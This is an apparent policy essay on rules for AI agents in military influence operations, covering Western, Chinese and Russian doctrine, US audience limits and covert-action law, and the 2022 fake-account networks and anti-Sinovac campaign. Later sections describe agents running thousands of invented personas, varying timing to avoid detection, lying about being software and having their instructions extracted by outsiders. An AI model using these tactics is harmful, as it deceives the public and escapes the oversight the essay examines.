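Neither incident involved AI, but both could happen with an agent. In the pandemic case, officers thought the existing limit did not stop them, so they probably would not have written it into an agent's instructions. Advisers had time to object because people prepared and ran the campaign at human speed. The wolf letter shows that even practice material can cause trouble, which is a reason to keep an agent away from real accounts during rehearsals.

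### France

The Ministère des Armées' *Éléments publics de doctrine militaire de lutte informatique d’influence (L2I)*, published in October 2021, sets out the public part of France's doctrine on online influence. Under this doctrine, the chief of the defence staff commands online influence operations under the President's authority and delegates control to the general in charge of cyber defence. The specialists belong to the CIAE, a joint influence center in Lyon, but take operational orders from that general. This centralized control makes it easier to coordinate influence with cyber operations.

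The ministry allows these operations only as part of military operations outside French territory. In peacetime they must respect the principle of non-intervention in other states' affairs, which the ministry says rules out influencing a foreign election, for example. The armed forces write separate rules of engagement for each operation.

Within those limits, the Ministère des Armées allows French forces to promote their own work on social media, weaken an adversary's legitimacy and persuade people involved in a crisis to act as France wishes. They may also use trickery to discredit a hostile information campaign, and mislead an adversary into revealing its plans. The ministry mentions AI only when describing the online environment. It warned in 2021 that software might write articles and run avatars that converse with real people, but did not say whether French forces could use such avatars.

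According to Bansept, an army colonel who took command of the CIAE in 2026, the armed forces adopted a wider doctrine for "influence and information warfare", DIA 10.0, in late 2023. The CIAE moved to the army's special operations command that October, although its digital group still works under the cyber general. France also has 14-person influence teams that can plan and conduct activities on their own in support of an army corps or a defense mission abroad. The digital group uses AI tools to detect and analyze hostile campaigns. In early 2026, the defense ministry's AI agency signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI. Bansept presents the agreement as a way to keep both analysis and content production on technology that France controls.

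Civilian control is less clearly organized. The foreign ministry leads the government's influence work, and Bansept writes that this has complicated coordination with the armed forces. A report by the Assemblée nationale lists two specialized committees, one for countering information manipulation and one for "informational issues". The government has never published the national influence strategy it promised in 2022. Bansept proposes a French concept of cognitive warfare that would set out permissions, red lines and measures of success, and asks how the armed forces can act against an adversary when no operation has been declared. An agent running continuously in peacetime would raise the same question.

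French officials say they refuse to lie, yet the doctrine permits deception. The two are compatible if officials refuse to lie to the public but not to enemy commanders, a distinction that neither Bansept nor the ministry states. Bansept also wants production and distribution channels that are "démarquées", which seems to mean not visibly linked to the armed forces. One precedent is a network of fake accounts aimed at African audiences, which Facebook removed in December 2020 and linked to people associated with the French military.

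### China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia publishes a procedure showing who approves an influence campaign or a single message. Outsiders rely on leaks, criminal charges, technical investigations and official statements about organization.

In China, the People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Since 2003 its political work rules have included the "three warfares": shaping public opinion, psychological warfare and the use of law as a weapon. A 2021 study by Paul Charon and Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer for the French military's research institute, which Bansept cites, describes a psychological warfare base in Fuzhou, opposite Taiwan. In April 2024 China dissolved the force that contained the base, and it has not said publicly which successor took over the base.

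Party departments for propaganda and for "united front" work, which cultivates sympathetic groups abroad, run their own campaigns, as do the security ministries. In April 2023, US prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass dissidents. Contractors are also involved. Files leaked in 2024 from the company i-Soon describe a product for steering opinion on Twitter, and documents from another company, GoLaxy, describe AI-run influence work. Such documents show what a company offered to officials, but not necessarily what officials approved or used.

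Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, told parliament in February 2017 that the armed forces had created information operations troops. Western governments attribute influence campaigns to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and to its civilian intelligence services. Private businesses have run some of the best-known operations. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, said in 2023 that he had founded the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg "troll factory". According to Bansept, France faced a Wagner-linked information campaign in the Sahel that used fake accounts and exploited historical grievances.

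The most detailed public evidence about who gives the orders comes from a US Justice Department affidavit of September 2024. It alleges that the Social Design Agency and other Russian companies ran copies of Western news sites under the direction of the Presidential Administration, particularly its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. The affidavit draws on the companies' internal documents and notes of meetings with officials. No court has tested the claim at trial. Still, these documents are better evidence of who gave instructions than of how well the campaign worked, because contractors have reason to exaggerate their success.

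Technical investigations usually reveal less about command. Viginum, the French agency that detects foreign digital interference, exposed the pro-Russian networks Portal Kombat and Matriochka in 2024. Investigators can connect websites and accounts to one another and sometimes to a company, but they rarely see the orders behind them. Bansept argues that France's adversaries operate without ethical constraints. The lack of published rules is weak evidence for that, because a state can keep strict internal approvals secret.

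The table covers public information up to early December 2026. Its last column refers to rules made specifically for influence operations, not to general principles on military AI.

| | Who approves | Permitted audiences | Hidden sponsorship | Published AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | The Council approves effects, audiences and limits; commanders approve products | Those the Council has approved | Messages are "generally attributable" to NATO, a member or a partner | None in the doctrine |
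| Britain | The Chief of the Defence Staff sets audiences and effects; commanders approve products | Those in the Chief's directive | Mostly open, with exceptions | None known |
| Canada | Unclear below the cabinet and the chief of the defence staff | Mainly adversaries; limited use at home | No separate national rule known | None known |
| France | The chief of the defence staff, under the President; the cyber general controls online operations | Audiences abroad; no influencing of foreign elections | Trickery and deception allowed; no general duty to name the sender | None in the 2021 text |
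| China | Party, military and security bodies; the approver of a given campaign is usually unknown | Nothing published | Nothing published; US prosecutors allege the use of fake accounts | None known |
| Russia | Allegedly the Presidential Administration for some campaigns; military and intelligence bodies for others | Nothing published | Nothing published; US prosecutors allege the use of fake news sites | None known |

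## Which audiences may be targeted

The main U.S. restriction on audiences is that PSYOP units may not direct their operations at Americans. They may try to influence foreigners, including neutral and friendly ones. The restriction rests on a definition in military doctrine, a Pentagon directive and a law on spending, which do not protect exactly the same people. These differences hardly mattered when aircraft dropped leaflets on a foreign riverbank, but they would matter more for an AI agent working on platforms that Americans also use.

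### Where the foreign-audience rule comes from

Doctrine defines PSYOP as operations to influence "foreign audiences", and Hegseth kept those words in the memorandum that restored the name PSYOP. Authority to conduct PSYOP therefore doesn't allow a commander to address Americans. The Joint Chiefs' 2010 doctrine explicitly barred PSYOP forces from targeting US citizens "at any time, in any location globally, or under any circumstances", a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD “Clarifies” Doctrine on Psychological Operations*. The 2014 edition, which replaced the 2010 doctrine, treats the limit as part of the definition.

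The Department of Defense's *Information Operations (IO)* (2013), better known as Directive 3600.01, applies to information operations more broadly. It forbids activities aimed at audiences in the United States or meant to manipulate what the public there does or thinks. This test depends on location, whereas the 2010 doctrine's depended on citizenship. The citizenship test covers an American engineer living in Manila but not a Filipino student in Ohio, and the location test does the reverse.

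Section 2241a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, enacted in October 2009, bars the Defense Department from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorizes it. Protect Democracy (2026), an American advocacy group, traces similar bans on federal spending back to 1951. The current government-wide ban also covers private contractors. Officials who break it risk removal or criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not authorized.

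Section 2241a does not define propaganda, but three months before it was enacted, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had interpreted nearly identical wording in the annual defense spending laws. GAO's *Department of Defense-Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009) concerned retired officers who commented on the Iraq and Afghanistan wars on television. The Pentagon had given them briefings, talking points and trips to Iraq and Guantánamo Bay. GAO had no doubt that the Pentagon was trying to win over the American public, but it found no violation, because the Pentagon had neither hidden its role nor paid the officers for favorable commentary.

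GAO looks for material that conceals its source, is purely partisan or glorifies the agency. It found a violation in 1987, after the State Department paid writers for articles supporting its Central America policy and readers could not tell who had paid. By this standard, an agent that sent unsigned posts to Americans would come close to what GAO condemned. One that named the Pentagon in every post might comply with the spending law but still violate Directive 3600.01.

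### What the Smith-Mundt Act does not cover

Discussions of military propaganda often cite the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948. In 2012, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* described the act and a later provision, the Zorinsky Amendment, as prohibiting the domestic distribution of material meant for foreign publics. But the U.S. Code now applies the amended restriction to the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which is in charge of government-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America, and to "no other department or agency". The wording before 2013 named only the United States Information Agency, which Congress has abolished.

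Congress loosened the restriction in 2013, so the two agencies may now supply their foreign programs to people in the United States who ask for them. They still may not use program funds to influence American opinion. The change did not free the Pentagon to influence American opinion either, because the Pentagon is bound by its own directive, its doctrine and section 2241a.

### Disaster information at home

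PSYOP soldiers may work inside the United States during a disaster. If a hurricane cuts the phone lines along the Louisiana coast, they can drive loudspeaker trucks through the towns and announce where to find drinking water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this civil authority information support rather than PSYOP, and it does not require a PSYOP program. A civilian agency leads the response, supplies the themes and approves every product that carries its messages.

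The Federation of American Scientists called this exception a near contradiction of the 2010 ban and suggested that the troops might "inform" Americans without "targeting" them. The difference is small, since an evacuation notice also aims to change what people do. An agent that repeated the civilian agency's list of shelters would easily fit the exception. But if it identified residents who were refusing to leave and wrote to each of them about their children, it would be using PSYOP methods on Americans, even for a good purpose.

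### How planners choose an audience

Abroad, the approved program limits who may be targeted by listing authorized and restricted audiences. Before anyone writes a message, analysts work out which of the listed groups are worth addressing.

In the campaign about floating mines, café owners on the harbor might be friendly and easy to reach, but they never see a mine. Trawler captains see mines but may keep quiet, because a report could close the fishing ground for a week. Deckhands might be the best audience, if they have phones and do not fear the captain. Working this out requires an analyst who knows the place. The Joint Chiefs want the study of an audience to cover politics, religion, economic conditions, literacy, taboos and venerated figures. The Army employs civilian analysts with advanced degrees and regional expertise for this work, and they can search an archive of government message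 traffic going back to October 1989.

Audiences change during the operation because analysis continues. Under the ordinary process, a person notices that the deckhands matter, checks whether the program includes them and, if it does not, sends the request to Washington. An agent, by contrast, could start writing to them as soon as their replies looked promising.

### When an agent picks the recipients

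Planners define a program's audience by who people are, such as adult fishermen on a certain coast, but an agent mostly has data on what accounts do. It may find that the best predictor of a useful reply is having commented on two posts about mines in the past week. That group will include many of the fishermen, along with a marine insurer in Boston, a reporter and a fifteen-year-old who likes ships. Nobody decided to add these other people, and the agent may have no reliable way to distinguish them from the fishermen.

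Conversations also cross borders. A fisherman complains about the unpaid reward, a cousin in New Jersey joins in, and the agent replies to both because they are in the same thread. Its first message went to an approved audience, but its third went to someone in the United States. Planners can map a radio transmitter's coverage area beforehand, but they can't map where the people who join a thread will be.

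SOCOM's wish to profile its critics and write to them individually raises a harder problem. Doctrine allows a target audience of one person, and Air Force analysts already produce behavioral profiles of individuals to support PSYOP. An enemy general would be an ordinary subject for such a profile, on a list that officials in Washington had approved, whereas an agent would notice critics because they disagreed with it. Many of them could be American, since American reporters and researchers follow these campaigns closely. SOCOM's document refers to "foreign target audiences", but the passage about critics that The Intercept quotes doesn't itself limit them by nationality.

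The case for writing to individuals is reasonable. If one foreign account is spreading a false story about a minefield, a direct reply disturbs fewer bystanders than a broadcast to the whole coast. But a person who disputes an American message may be right. The Intercept recalls a secret Pentagon campaign, exposed by Reuters in 2024, that called China's Sinovac vaccine "fake", although the World Health Organization had described it as safe and effective. A doctor who corrected those posts would have been trying to discredit American messages, and an agent with the abilities SOCOM requested could have selected the doctor for a personal reply.

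### Journalists, allies and children

The American definition of a target audience makes no exception for foreign journalists, allied populations or children. Their protection depends on the program's list of restricted audiences, on other agreements and on the judgment of the people who approve the messages.

Journalists are a difficult audience because they pass messages on. A foreign reporter who believes an agent's post may publish it, and an American newspaper may then pick up the story. Paying for coverage has caused trouble before. The National Security Archive's *Rumsfeld's Roadmap to Propaganda* (2006) lists a January 2006 *Los Angeles Times* report on a military program that paid Iraqi media to print favorable stories, apparently against a 2003 Pentagon directive. Some journalists abroad are also US citizens, and a filter that checks only for accounts inside the United States would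 not remove an American correspondent in Baghdad.

Allies are permitted audiences, since the Joint Chiefs include "friendly" groups in the definition. In Guatemala in 2012, where the government was a partner in the operation, radio messages told coastal residents that their government was working with the United States against smugglers, partly to counter claims that American troops had come to invade. The Sinovac campaign, by contrast, secretly addressed people in the Philippines, a treaty ally, about public health. Agreements with a host country may limit what a PSYOP unit does there, and the ambassador can object, but the host government may never notice an agent working from a server in Florida.

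A complete ban on messages to children would block warnings about mines, which are a standard subject for these programs. Children need these warnings because they pick up things they find on beaches. A sensible restriction would therefore depend on the message, permitting a warning not to touch a mine but forbidding an appeal to report on a parent. The agent would still have to guess who is a child, and many children give a false age online.

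### Data about Americans

An agent has to identify Americans before it can exclude them from its audience. It might use location, phone prefixes, language, friends and old posts. A more accurate filter will usually need more of this information, much of it about the Americans it is meant to exclude.

Directive 3600.01 requires information operations staffs to coordinate their information gathering with the Pentagon's intelligence activities, under procedures that protect "US persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, and many American companies and associations. Staffs must also be trained in intelligence oversight. But the procedures were written for intelligence units, and it is less clear how they apply to a PSYOP contractor whose software reads millions of public posts.

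The case of the retired officers shows that agencies may lawfully spend money on some monitoring of Americans. The Pentagon paid Omnitec Solutions about $1.8 million over three years for reports on media coverage, which included the names of officers who had commented and excerpts from what they said. GAO allowed this because an agency may study coverage to inform the public better. GAO did not rule on privacy, and its reasoning would not easily extend to a profile that an AI agent builds to change one critic's mind.

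Advertising systems offer a less intrusive method. A buyer can tell the platform to exclude the United States, and the platform does so without giving the buyer a list of Americans. This works for paid posts targeted by location, but it does not exclude Americans who live abroad or help with an agent that reads replies and chooses whom to answer.

### A filter that misses 1,000 Americans

Suppose the agent for the mine campaign starts with 1,000,000 accounts that have discussed shipping in the region, and 2 percent of them belong to Americans. The unit runs a filter that removes 95 percent of the American accounts but also mistakenly removes 1 percent of the foreign ones.

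| | American accounts | Foreign accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Removed by the filter | 19,000 | 9,800 |
| Still in the audience | 1,000 | 970,200 |

About one account in a thousand is now American. If the agent sends each account ten messages, Americans will receive 10,000 of them. A filter that catches 99 percent of Americans would still leave 200, and one that catches 99.9 percent would leave 20.

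The share of Americans in the audience can also grow after filtering. Suppose about one in a thousand of the accounts that pass the filter is American, and the agent then concentrates on the 10,000 accounts most likely to reply. If the Americans are ten times as likely as the others to be in that group because they write fluent English, about 100 of the 10,000 would be American, or one in a hundred. A unit that tested the filter only at the start would not notice the increase.

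The two tests also cover different people. If 400 of the remaining 1,000 Americans live abroad, Directive 3600.01's ban on addressing audiences in the United States covers only the other 600, while the 2010 doctrine would have covered all 1,000. Some of the 970,200 foreign accounts may belong to people living in the United States. The directive covers them too, but a filter for Americans is not designed to find them.

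Whether the unit has broken the rule depends on what it means to target someone. On the permissive reading, targeting depends on purpose. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, approved an *Information Operations Roadmap* in 2003 that treated the line between foreign and domestic audiences as increasingly "a question of USG [U.S. government] intent". On that view the 1,000 Americans are incidental, and the filter is good evidence that the unit did not intend to reach them. The program format gives this reading some support, because it requires planners to estimate the exposure of unintended audiences, which would be unnecessary if all such exposure were forbidden. The National Security Archive, which obtained the roadmap, objected that it called for boundaries but supplied none. If only purpose matters, there is no limit on how many Americans the unit may reach incidentally, whether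 1,000 or 100,000.

The strict reading starts from the 2010 wording, which allowed no exceptions. On this reading, an American who overhears a broadcast meant for the coast is a bystander, but one who receives a reply quoting their own post is the agent's target, even if the agent misidentified them as a foreigner. A unit that accepted this reading could still publish open posts, but it could not let an agent reply to strangers or message them privately, because no filter would screen out every American.

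America's civilian broadcasters work under a rule between the two. The US Agency for Global Media, successor to the Broadcasting Board of Governors, tells them that incidental American exposure is lawful if they are not targeting Americans (USAGM 2019). They must take "all steps" to ensure they are not, including excluding the United States when they pay to promote a post. The agency also distinguishes between content that people seek out and content pushed to them. An American may visit a broadcaster's website, but an app offered in the American app store should have its news alerts switched off unless the user asks for them. If a platform cannot keep pushed content away from Americans, broadcasters may not use that platform until the agency has reviewed it.

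These guidelines do not bind the military. Under them, a public post in the mine campaign would be treated much like the website, and a reply or private message much like the alert. The strict reading is more persuasive for replies and private messages, because the agent selects each recipient. The permissive reading makes more sense for public posts, provided the unit excludes Americans where it can.

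Once a unit knows about its mistakes, it is harder for it to claim that it did not intend to target Americans. If a recipient mentions living in Ohio and the agent goes on persuading, the exposure is no longer incidental on either reading. Investigators could not question the agent about its purpose, so they would have to examine its instructions, the filter's error rate and what the officers did after learning that Americans were still on the list.

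## Whether the sender is named: attribution and the law on covert action

A program's attribution plan determines whether the people on its audience list learn who sent a message. American planners have three options. Under *immediate attribution*, the product names its source when the audience sees it. Under *delayed attribution*, the sponsor acknowledges the message only later. Under *non-attribution*, the sponsor does not plan to acknowledge it.

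The Joint Chiefs of Staff require planners to fill in four entries on attribution in every program: the source, which may be the United States alone or a partner country or organization; the timing, with any restrictions on delay; the techniques; and whether non-attribution "is/is not authorized". Planners who choose to delay attribution must also work out how the source will be acknowledged. If a unit wants to leave the American name off its posters after the program has begun, it must go back to the official who approved the program.

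In the campaign about floating mines, a poster with immediate attribution would carry the navy's crest. With delayed attribution, it might show only a telephone number until the navy claimed it a month later. A non-attributed poster would only ever show the number. All three could be truthful about mines. An unsigned poster leaves readers to guess who made it, but one signed by an invented fishermen's union would mislead them about who made it. The rules for a program that permits the unsigned poster should therefore specify separately whether the invented union is permitted.

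The same 2014 publication notes that the Chairman's instruction containing the standing programs "does not authorize covert MISO". A program can still permit non-attribution, because under American law an operation with a hidden sponsor is not always covert action.

### Covert and clandestine

The US military distinguishes between "clandestine" and "covert" operations, although the two words mean much the same in everyday English. A clandestine operation conceals the activity, while a covert operation conceals the sponsor, as DeVine (2022) explains in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, written for the Congressional Research Service. Divers who survey a beach at night work clandestinely because they hope nobody will ever know they came. A newspaper that depends on secret foreign money is covert because anyone can buy a copy but nobody knows who funds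 it. An influence campaign with a hidden sponsor is likewise covert rather than clandestine, since people must notice its messages to be influenced by them.

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". No agency may spend money on a covert action until the President issues a finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours, but a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action.

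The President normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees of Congress before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the report can go to eight congressional leaders instead. Since 2014 the President has also had to prepare a written plan for responding if the activity becomes public. No covert action may aim to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

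The statute exempts "traditional" military activities but does not define them. In 1991 the members of Congress who negotiated the final text explained that they meant activities under a US military commander, within an overall operation that the United States acknowledged. The activities also had to be connected with hostilities that were under way or that national leaders had approved planning for. An individual activity could stay secret as long as the overall operation was acknowledged. An unsigned leaflet for the conscripts on the river would qualify, but a hidden campaign in a peaceful country, with no war in prospect, would be hard to fit within the exemption.

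In 1990, the Senate Intelligence Committee took a stricter view, writing that efforts to sway a country's public opinion while concealing American sponsorship needed a presidential finding even when they supported a possible military operation. According to DeVine, the Pentagon classifies such work as "operational preparation of the environment" and counts it as traditional military activity.

Congress largely settled the dispute in the Pentagon's favor in December 2019. Section 1631 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, provides that a clandestine military operation in the information environment counts as a traditional military activity. The President or the Secretary of Defense must authorize the operation, which may serve any of several purposes, including influence where there are no hostilities.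 The definition requires an intent that the operation "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is nearly the wording that defines covert action.

A network of fake foreign personas that the military runs in peacetime is therefore covert under the military's dictionary but clandestine under statute, and it needs no presidential finding. Lawfare describes section 1631 as repeating what Congress had already done for cyber operations. In that earlier law, legislators complained that doubts about the military exception had limited the Pentagon to actions it could take openly, without deniability.

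Section 1631 does not authorize any particular operation. It requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees every quarter on all clandestine operations of this kind, and a senior adviser to issue standards for attribution. In December 2022 Congress added section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires faster reporting on PSYOP plans.

| | Covert action | Clandestine military influence operation |
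|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes it | The President, in a finding | The President or the Secretary of Defense |
| Who in Congress learns of it | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The defense committees |
| When they learn of it | Normally before it begins | Within 48 hours after a combatant commander's new plan begins or changes scope, and in quarterly briefings |
| Influencing Americans | Forbidden | The Pentagon may not fund operations designed to do it |
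| If it becomes public | The President must already have a written response plan | The Secretary must promptly tell the defense committees, as far as practicable |

### The accounts exposed in 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave researchers part of the data. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes a series of hidden campaigns that ran for almost five years. They targeted audiences in Central Asia, Afghanistan, Iran and the Arabic-speaking Middle East, promoting American interests and attacking Russia, China and Iran.

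Twitter's original data covered 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, some of which belonged to an open American messaging program. Meta's data covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The operators gave fake personas computer-generated faces and made some of them administrators of sham news outlets, including ten in Central Asia. One outlet, Vostochnaya Pravda, claimed to debunk myths and share "absolute facts".

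Few people paid attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 percent of the hidden accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) counted about 22,000 accounts following the Facebook pages and 12,000 following the Instagram accounts, and roughly $2,500 spent on advertising. Two videos did go viral in Central Asia, with hundreds of thousands of views, but one was a non-political news clip about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert.

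The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared a connection to the US military. This is some evidence that hiding the sponsor brought little benefit, although those two accounts may have had more time or money to build a following, and follower counts do not measure persuasion.

Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not name a sponsor. That November, Meta (2022) linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military".

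The Pentagon had known about the problem for two years. Nakashima's September 2022 Washington Post article, *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*, reports that Facebook executive David Agranovich contacted Christopher Miller, then a senior Pentagon official for special operations, in the summer of 2020. Agranovich warned that if Facebook could find the accounts, America's adversaries could too. After the change of administration, he took the complaint to the White House.

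Colin Kahl, then Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, ordered a review. A draft concluded that policies, training, oversight and coordination with the State Department and the CIA all needed tightening. It attributed cases of false information to poor training and poor supervision of contractors rather than to a systemic fault. Two officials told Nakashima that Pentagon leaders did little with the draft until the researchers published in August 2022. Kahl, whose office approves stand-alone programs, then gave the commands until the following month to report whom their operations had addressed, which tools they had used, why they had chosen those tactics and how well the tactics had worked.

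Section 1631 had contributed to this. "Combatant commanders got really excited," one defense official recalled, and contractors were just as eager for the work. But the same official said military leaders had no training in overseeing technically complex operations that contractors ran for them.

### The campaign against Sinovac

The Pentagon's internal review also uncovered a campaign against Chinese vaccines that began in the spring of 2020. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) first made the campaign public in June 2024. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan, and China was offering masks and, later, vaccines to poorer countries. In July 2020 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, asked China for early access to its vaccine and promised to stop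 challenging Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed officials in Washington for permission to respond. The United States was vaccinating its own people first and had little vaccine to offer other countries. An officer involved in the campaign told Reuters, "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's."

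At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected in calls with the Pentagon, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. Their opposition might once have stopped the operation, because the Pentagon used to need the embassy's approval for psychological operations in a country at peace. But in 2019 Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, had signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat and let commanders bypass the State Department when acting against those two countries.

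With Esper's order and section 1631 both in force, the military could hide its role without a presidential finding or the ambassador's consent. Reuters identifies Braga as the campaign's advocate but does not name the official who approved it. The order removed a safeguard because of who the adversary was, even though the people reading the messages were citizens of a treaty ally.

Soldiers and contractors at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida, ran the accounts. Reuters found at least 300 on X (formerly Twitter) that matched former officials' descriptions of the Philippine operation, nearly all created in the summer of 2020. They posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Their posts disparaged Chinese masks and test kits as well as the vaccine.

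US Central Command ran its own version in the Middle East and Central Asia. In an internal investigation, X traced more than 150 fake accounts to the command and its contractors. The accounts exploited a fear that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which would lead some Muslims to refuse it. Sinovac has said that it made the vaccine without pig products, and many Islamic authorities held that a life-saving vaccine would be permissible even if it contained them.

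Stopping the campaign took about a year. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020, and the Pentagon promised to end its messages about COVID-19 but did not. Facebook went to President Biden's National Security Council in early 2021, and the council ordered a halt that spring. Some anti-vaccine posts continued through April, and other deceptive posts about the pandemic ran into the summer. Reuters could not determine why the order took so long to take effect.

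The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but nobody knows how many people they dissuaded from getting vaccinated. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that it was impossible to measure the campaign's impact. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million. But Sinovac had become available only that March, and a scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary.

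The Pentagon has since withdrawn parts of Esper's order, according to a senior defense official. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence, and the policy restricts "broad population messaging". The review also faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

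### Invented people by the thousand

Somebody in Tampa had to write as each of those Filipino personas and keep its details consistent. If one contractor can manage ten personas convincingly, 300 personas require 30 contractors and 10,000 require 1,000. A language-model agent removes most of that limit. It can give each persona a hometown, a trade and a way of writing, and keep track of what each has told every acquaintance.

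An agent would also avoid some of the mistakes that exposed the older networks. In three of the four groups that Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied, the accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, as a scheduling program would. An agent can easily vary its timing and wording. But X identified Central Command's accounts from internet addresses and browser data, which better writing does not disguise.

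A larger network is also more likely to be exposed. Suppose investigators have a one in 1,000 chance of tracing any given persona in a month, and each chance is independent. The probability that they trace at least one that month is about 26 percent with 300 personas and over 99.9 percent with 10,000. Accounts in a real network share equipment and habits, so the chances are not independent, and tracing one account may lead investigators to many others.

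The program format has no entry for the number of personas. A commander who approves unsigned posts about mines may expect a few accounts that pass on a telephone number. An agent with the same permission could create 5,000 fictional fishermen who all say the navy paid them promptly. Each story would be false, and together they would mislead people on the coast about what their neighbors think. A planner could prevent this by capping the number of accounts and forbidding personas to claim personal experience.

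### "Are you a bot?"

Some insurgents who heard the American radio messages in Afghanistan tried to call back on the same frequency, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Callers get no answer from a prerecorded message, so its senders never have to identify themselves. An influence agent holds conversations, so someone will eventually ask it whether it is a machine and whom it works for.

These are separate questions, and an agent could be honest about either one while hiding the other. Here are four ways the agent in the mine campaign might introduce itself:

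| | Admits to being software | Passes as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Names the United States | "I'm an automated account run by the US Navy." | "I'm Petty Officer Reyes, US Navy." |
| Hides the United States | "I'm an automated harbor safety assistant." | "I'm Tomas. I fish from the north pier." |

The law on covert action addresses only whether the sponsor is named, not whether the agent admits to being software. An agent that says it is software but conceals the navy's role is still clandestine, while one that poses as an invented petty officer is open about its sponsor even though it hides that it is software. The news site La Tilde, for example, carries a notice of US government funding but has no bylines to tell readers whether a person or software wrote the articles.

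Planners can foresee both questions, so it makes sense to settle the answers in the attribution plan. An agent under immediate attribution can tell the truth. Under non-attribution, it can refuse to say who runs the account, which will make some people suspicious, or it can lie. Lying in answer to a direct question goes further than leaving a poster unsigned, and an official who authorized an unsigned poster has not clearly authorized lying.

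Delayed attribution is even harder. A navy can acknowledge a leaflet with one press release, because everyone in the area saw the same leaflet. If an agent has held 10,000 private conversations, many of the people it talked to will never see the press release. To tell them who they had been talking to, the navy would need a record of every conversation and a way to reach each person again, perhaps after the platform had closed the accounts.

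The agent may also disclose its sponsor without its operators intending it, because outsiders can divert such systems, as Khlaaf warned in The Intercept. A reader who persuaded an agent to reveal its instructions would turn a non-attributed program into an attributed one, a change that otherwise requires a decision in Washington.

### Platform rules and AI labels

No American law bars fictitious accounts, as The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare* pointed out. Platform companies do bar them. Twitter removed the 2022 accounts for "platform manipulation and spam", and Meta did so for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Both rules concern deception about who is behind an account, so a network can break them whether people or software write its posts.

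Neither company treated the American military as exempt in principle. A US official summarized Agranovich's message to the Pentagon for Nakashima: "It violates our policies. We will enforce our policies." But when Facebook first complained in 2020, the military replied that it used many of the accounts for counterterrorism, and some of them stayed up. A commander can therefore have every permission the government requires and still depend on a private company to leave the accounts up.

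Laws on labeling AI offer the audience little protection against a military agent. The European Union's AI Act generally requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and it requires disclosure of deepfakes. But it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of organization uses them, so a contractor's agent is excluded too. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity only when the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote, so it does not cover a campaign about mines on a foreign coast.

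Civilian rules may still affect military influence operations indirectly. The AI Act also requires the makers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. If a PSYOP unit used a commercial product, the marks might remain in its images or videos and show that they were AI-generated, even though the unit had no duty to disclose this.

SOCOM's assurances do not fill this gap. Its spokesperson also promised The Intercept "accountability and transparency", but a unit could be accountable and transparent to its superiors by keeping good records, without telling its audience anything.

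### The case for hiding the sponsor, and what exposure costs

Officials told Nakashima that most American military influence work is done openly, but they defended some exceptions. One is entering a closed terrorist chat group, where an American name would end the conversation. Another is making a view seem to come from an Afghan woman or an Iranian student, because it may then persuade more people. Hiding the sponsor can also protect the audience. A conscript may be punished if his officers find an American leaflet in his pocket, but he can more easily explain an unsigned map of the river crossing.

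Some defense officials also argue that rivals already operate this way and that the United States would be foolish to leave such operations to them. Michael Lumpkin, who once oversaw information operations policy at the Pentagon, accepts a narrow role for clandestine influence, with "intrusive oversight" by military and civilian leaders. State Department officials objected more fundamentally to using fake personas to promote American policy, even when the policy and the facts were sound, because the personas would create a false appearance of grassroots support.

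The chat group is the strongest of these examples because it has few members and its purpose depends on concealment. The argument from credibility is weaker, since few people engaged with the invented personas in the 2022 network. An agent might write more persuasively than the contractors did, which would strengthen the argument for concealment but also increase the harm when a message is wrong.

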